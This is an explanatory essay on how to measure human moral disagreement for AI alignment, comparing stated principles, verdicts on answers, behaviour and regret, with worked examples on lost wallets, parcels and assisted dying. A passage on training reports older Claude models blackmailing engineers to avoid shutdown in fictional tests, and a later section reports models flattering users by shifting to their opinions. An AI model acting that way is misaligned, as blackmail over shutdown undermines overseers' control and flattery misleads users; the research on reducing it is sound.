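*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' choices with those of people who had judged the same cases in earlier studies. In one experiment, one kidney was available for two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Across 14 cases, 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority. For eight models, all now fairly old, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when allowed to, although people often wanted to.

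An earlier study, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in everyday disputes. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's degree, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had given 51,776 verdicts on these dilemmas. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's percentage of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's.

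Models came close to the human figure when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas, OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict will be off by 5 points when people split 95 to 5 and by 50 points when they split evenly, however well it understands the dispute. So the result shows that asking a model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the range of human opinion, but it doesn't show that the model can't recognise a hard case. The comparison is also flawed because the users read the original posts, while the models read another model's retellings, which may have left out some details that divided people.

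People and models differed more in their reasons than their verdicts might suggest. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that each mentioned into 60 categories. People's ten most common values made up 35 per cent of their mentions, while the models' ten most common made up 82 per cent, even though the two lists shared nine values. When the researchers gave the models values that people typically mention on each topic, the average gap in verdicts fell from 22 to 8 points. The models could evidently produce a wider range of verdicts, but didn't do so unprompted.

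A developer who uses such models as annotators to save money would therefore underestimate disagreement about both verdicts and justifications. A values questionnaire wouldn't reveal the problem. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models answered consistently within an abstract moral questionnaire and within a set of concrete cases, but the two sets of answers conflicted.

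### The choice of requests

These studies don't show that people disagree less about answers than about principles. PRISM's participants overwhelmingly wanted factual, helpful answers, but most of them preferred another model to the most popular one. The moral graph points towards less disagreement about answers, but its participants never rated the answers it would lead to. The measures also have no common scale, so an average of 88 out of 100 for factuality can't be compared with a 45 per cent chance of coming first out of four.

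Even with a common scale, the result would depend heavily on which requests the researchers picked. Suppose that 95 per cent of people prefer the same one of two answers to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, and that people split evenly on a contested one. Two people picked at random will agree about 90 per cent of the time on the ordinary request and 50 per cent of the time on the contested one. With no change in anyone's opinions, overall agreement will be 86 per cent if nine requests in ten are ordinary and 54 per cent if nine in ten are contested.

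Most of these researchers sought out contested requests. OpenAI used ones where the ideal answer might be subjective. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for controversy in a third of the conversations, which were more likely to be about abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. When participants could talk about anything, they leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture. Focusing on contested requests makes sense for studying disagreement, but it would exaggerate how often a chatbot's users disagree in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues found plenty of disagreement even over everyday requests, because they made sure that the answers expressed different values. Such disagreement can go unnoticed when the answers are too similar.

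None of these studies reports a between-country share for AI answers, so their results can't yet be compared with the figures for values and wallets. Community Alignment may make that comparison possible, because it includes 2,582 requests that at least ten people judged. Where annotators from several countries saw the same request and answers, researchers could calculate the share and compare it with the share for the corresponding World Values Survey questions. But the annotators chose among answers designed to differ in values, so they probably disagreed more than people would about the answers chatbots usually give.

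## Which measure should guide how much disagreement an AI system must handle?

The best measure depends mostly on what the system does and who has to live with the result, so a chatbot that answers questions may need a different measure from a system that allocates kidneys. Suppose a company plans to release the same chatbot in Leila's country and in Piet's. Its designers want to know where one answer will suit nearly everyone, and where they will need to offer several or let users choose. They could ask people about their principles, ask them to judge the chatbot's answers, observe how they behave, or estimate regret, which is how much each group would lose, by its own values, if the chatbot followed the other's.

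### Stated principles

A chatbot will get requests that no survey asked about. Principles are attractive mainly because people can agree on them before anyone knows what those requests will be.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers building AI to follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and finds each incomplete. Stealing may be in a user's interest, but that doesn't entitle her or her assistant to steal. Principles can combine these aims with limits. A system might do what its user wants unless that would harm someone else, and it might also consider animals and future people, who can't give it instructions. Because people hold many reasonable and conflicting moral beliefs, Gabriel thinks developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite those differences, rather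 than look for the true moral theory and program it in.

Value questionnaires don't address that question. Leila puts honesty above loyalty, but she may still think it unfair for a company to build her ranking into an assistant that Piet also uses. Countries with very different values could still agree on fair rules for AI, and countries that share most values could disagree about who gets to set those rules. A designer persuaded by Gabriel would therefore learn little from a country's scores on Schwartz's ten value types, and should ask people directly about rules for AI.

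But principles are vague. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that instructions don't cover every situation, so a model needs to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when they don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that few people would disagree with the five values, and that the values often conflict. A survey that asked whether AI should be honest and careful would probably find almost no disagreement between any two countries, much as nearly all of Prothro and Grigg's voters endorsed democracy.

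The Spec goes further than the list. Someone who asks for help with an angry email may later regret sending it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. That settles a conflict between faithfulness and care for one kind of case, and people could reasonably object to it. A designer would learn more by asking people how the model should handle the email than by asking whether they value care.

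Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. That is a more useful question than whether they share the values, provided they see some hard cases.

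### Verdicts on the system's answers

People who judge a chatbot's answers are judging what its users will get. They can read the reply to an angry email and say whether it's acceptable, so nobody has to guess how they would apply "care" in that case. Few measures are better when the product is finished and the requests are known.

But verdicts cover only the cases that researchers have asked about, and a system may treat a nearly identical case differently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak, but has been told to hold off until a legal review. The researchers worded each situation five ways, without changing any number or morally relevant fact, and ran each wording 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording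 alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

That is the worst case, not a typical one. Still, if a model intervenes almost every time with one wording and almost never with another, it has no settled way of handling leaks, so people who approve of its first response haven't approved of how it handles them. This sensitivity to wording could also distort comparisons between countries. If people in Piet's country read a translated request that the model had answered differently, they might seem to disagree with Leila's compatriots when the two groups had judged different decisions.

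Razeghi raises a related problem with ratings of fixed answers, which is that raters see only single answers. In a real conversation, each reply affects what the user says next, and an early reply can limit what the system can sensibly do later.

Developers also use verdicts to train their systems, so it matters whether a system that learns from approved examples will behave well in other cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

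The researchers then tried examples quite unlike the tests, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. These examples worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of its conduct. Training on test-like cases could lower the test score, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits that the researchers had kept separate.

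The tests involved blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Hardly anyone defends these, so the results don't show how a model would handle questions that divide people. They do suggest that a developer can't rely on thousands of approved answers to teach a system how to act in other situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which version of a Model Spec they had been trained on beforehand. People could therefore approve every example in the final training without knowing which values the system would apply to new cases.

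Disagreement over justifications therefore matters more here than it did for Toulmin's commissioners, who could recommend a rule without agreeing on why. Suppose Leila would return a stranger's wallet because keeping it is theft, and Piet would return it because the owner is upset. A system taught Leila's reason will probably also return cash to a rich company that would never miss it, while one taught Piet's reason might not. Designers who plan to teach reasons need to know how much people disagree about them, even where everyone agrees about the cases.

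### Behaviour

The sacrifices people make seem a better sign of what they care about than what they tell an interviewer. Developers can also collect a great deal of data on behaviour. Gabriel grants that a system trained on this data could respond quickly to real situations and avoid doing things nobody wants.

A robot that learned to handle lost property by perfectly copying the clerks in the wallet experiment would let down about half of the owners. The clerks themselves might well object, since some of them were presumably just busy or forgetful and wouldn't want anyone to build those failings into a machine.

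Gabriel has deeper objections. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction. They also want to restrict what others do in private, and sometimes to hurt them. And people who have had few opportunities may stop hoping for more. If villagers never ask for a doctor because no doctor has ever come, a system that learned from their requests would treat medicine as something they don't want.

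One remedy is to ask what people would choose if they were informed and rational. That would remove many mistakes, but designers would have to decide which choices are mistakes, so they would no longer be relying on behaviour alone. It also wouldn't help with malice, because a fully informed person can still want to hurt someone.

Behaviour is more useful as evidence about people's circumstances. If the police in Piet's town keep the cash from lost wallets, a good assistant will tell him to contact the owner directly, whatever people there say about honesty.

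Joel Leibo and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, would give local practice a much larger role. They would drop the assumption that rational people will eventually converge on the same values if they have enough information and time to talk. If many disagreements will persist, an AI system can instead aim to act appropriately where it is working. Designers would then study what people in a community do and what they praise or punish, which combines behaviour with verdicts. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, similarly want communities to be able to customise AI systems, and want many legitimate bodies to oversee them instead of one.

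Local practice can be cruel. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a universal moral threshold that no local custom can override, and lets cultures weigh considerations differently above it. This is sensible, but someone has to set the threshold. Countries' views on whether homosexuality is justifiable have diverged especially fast. Many people on one side think basic rights are at stake, while many on the other think local morality should decide. Whoever sets the threshold would have to take a side, even though designers might have hoped to leave such questions to local communities.

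### Regret and agreement

A designer with limited time can use regret to decide where to start. Questions where a wrong answer would seriously harm someone come first, even if people rarely disagree about them, and the many disputes over style can wait.

Unfortunately, this requires a number for how good each outcome is by each person's values. To add up different people's regrets, a designer also needs a common unit, and nobody has one for Leila's honesty and Piet's loyalty.

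Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest a partial way around this. They propose that AI systems approximate what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. One formula they use, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together each party's gain from an option, compared with having no agreement, and selects the option with the highest product.

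Suppose Leila and Piet run a shop and are choosing an assistant to answer customers. Piet's brother works there and sometimes loses parcels. The table lists what the assistant could tell a customer about a parcel he has lost, and how much better off Leila and Piet would each be than with no assistant.

| What the assistant tells the customer | Gain to Leila | Gain to Piet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
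| Piet's brother lost the parcel | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The shop made a mistake | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| The courier lost the parcel | 2 | 9 | 18 |

Admitting that the shop made a mistake has the highest product. It also has the lowest total regret. Leila and Piet each fall 3 points short of their favourite option, for a total of 6, compared with 8 for each of the other two options.

If Piet's gains are measured in units a hundredth the size, they become 100, 600 and 900. Every product is then a hundred times larger, so admitting the mistake still has the largest. But the total regrets become 800 for naming the brother, 303 for admitting the mistake and 8 for blaming the courier. A designer who added up regrets would have the assistant lie about the courier because of an arbitrary choice of units.

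The product also has a weakness, because it depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. If Piet could get a different assistant worth 5 points to him on the original scale, his gain from admitting the mistake would drop to 1 and his gain from blaming the courier to 4. The products would then be 7 and 8, so the courier would get the blame. People with good alternatives can hold out for more, and the product reflects that advantage.

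Levine and colleagues would also count everyone else the decision affects. The courier would never agree to take the blame, so counting him rules out that option. Deciding who counts as a party may therefore matter more than the choice of formula.

Real negotiations take a lot of time and effort, so Levine and colleagues propose easier substitutes. A system could simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. It would use a more demanding method only when the likely improvement was worth the extra effort. A simple rule is enough for a lost parcel, but a new kind of medical decision might justify bringing people together to discuss it.

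When language models judged who should get a kidney, their verdicts were much more uniform than people's. So a model that simulated a negotiation between two patients' families might quickly find a deal that the real families would reject.

### Presenting, adopting or mirroring views

After measuring a disagreement, designers still have to decide how the system should respond to it. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) describe three options that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. A system can present the range of reasonable views, adopt a view that someone asks for, or mirror a population by giving each answer about as often as its members do.

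To present the range of moral views, designers need to know which views people hold and why, but not how many people hold each one. To mirror a population, they need those numbers. To build a system that adopts a view on request, they need neither the full range nor the numbers, but people who hold that view should be able to recognise it in the answer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues object that a system can match a population's views while flattering every user. Suppose 70 per cent of users accept some practice and 30 per cent reject it. A chatbot that tells each user what they already think will approve of the practice in 70 per cent of conversations. Its answers match the population's views, but no user hears an opposing view from it.

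In their small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's opinion, and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that people also disagree about what makes a reason good. Both models are fairly old, but developers still have to guard against flattery. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask OpenAI's model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it.

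### A question about assisted dying

Euthanasia is also among the subjects on which countries have diverged fastest since the 1980s. How much of that disagreement an AI system must handle depends on who is asking and why.

Suppose first that a woman with a terminal illness, who lives where assisted dying is legal, asks a chatbot whether she should apply. Her own principles, and how much she would lose by them if she chose wrongly, matter far more than what most of her compatriots think. Regret is easiest to use in this case because it involves mainly one person's values, so there is less need for a common unit to compare losses between people. If she applies and later withdraws, she loses little, but a death she wouldn't have wanted on reflection can't be undone. Waiting can also harm her if it means months of severe pain or losing the capacity to decide.

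The chatbot can't calculate any of this for her, but it can ask what she fears most, whether her doctors have done all they can to relieve her pain, and whether anyone is pressing her to apply. If someone is, or if she seems to be in immediate danger, it should help her reach a person who can protect her.

She may have stopped seeing friends because she likes being alone, or because she is ashamed of needing help. Surveys can alert designers that patients in some cultures expect their families to share in such decisions, but the chatbot still has to ask whether she expects this. If she asks for advice from within her religion, the chatbot can give it. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance a person has agreed to, as she has here, from goals someone else has set for her.

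Now imagine that someone asks whether assisted dying is wrong, without mentioning a personal situation. The designers need a default answer for the public, and the best measure is people's verdicts on possible answers. Suppose 70 per cent of people in Leila's country accept assisted dying and only 30 per cent in Piet's do. Researchers then show people an answer that explains the main arguments on each side, and 80 per cent in both countries find it acceptable. In that case, the designers have much less disagreement to deal with than the opinion figures suggested.

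OpenAI has said that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but that defaults are powerful. The designers should still find out who the 20 per cent who reject the answer are. If they all belong to a religious minority that makes up a quarter of the population, then 80 per cent of that minority reject it. The answer may misstate the minority's reasons, in which case the designers could ask its members to correct it. But some people will reject any balanced answer because they think the question shouldn't be treated as open.

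Finally, suppose a parliament asks a system for advice on a bill to legalise assisted dying. Members on both sides may praise the briefing and still disagree bitterly about the bill. Their verdicts on the briefing would then badly understate the disagreement, because the law will bind people who voted against it.

Regret is more informative here. Under a ban, some patients will suffer for months against their will. Under a permissive law, some sick or disabled people may feel pressure to die, and some doctors may have to take part in something they consider killing. The system can describe what each group would lose, judged by that group's own values, without adding the losses together. That may be enough to improve the bill. For example, letting doctors refuse would remove much of their loss, and patients would lose little wherever other doctors are willing to take part.

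Behaviour also matters more here than for the other two questions, because a law's effects depend on what people do. Records from places where assisted dying is legal could show who applies and whether doctors follow the safeguards. That might persuade an opponent who mainly worries about pressure on vulnerable patients, but not one who thinks intentional killing is always wrong. The records also need careful interpretation, since few applications could mean that few patients want to die this way or that few doctors will help them.

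To look for a law that everyone would agree to, as Levine and colleagues recommend, the parliament would first have to decide what to compare each bill with. If it compares bills with the present ban, the ban's supporters can only lose from legalisation, so no bill to legalise benefits everyone and the ban stays. If it compares them with having no settled law, so that courts decide each case and some patients travel abroad to die, both sides might gain from clear rules. The system can explain what follows from each comparison, but the parliament has to choose one.
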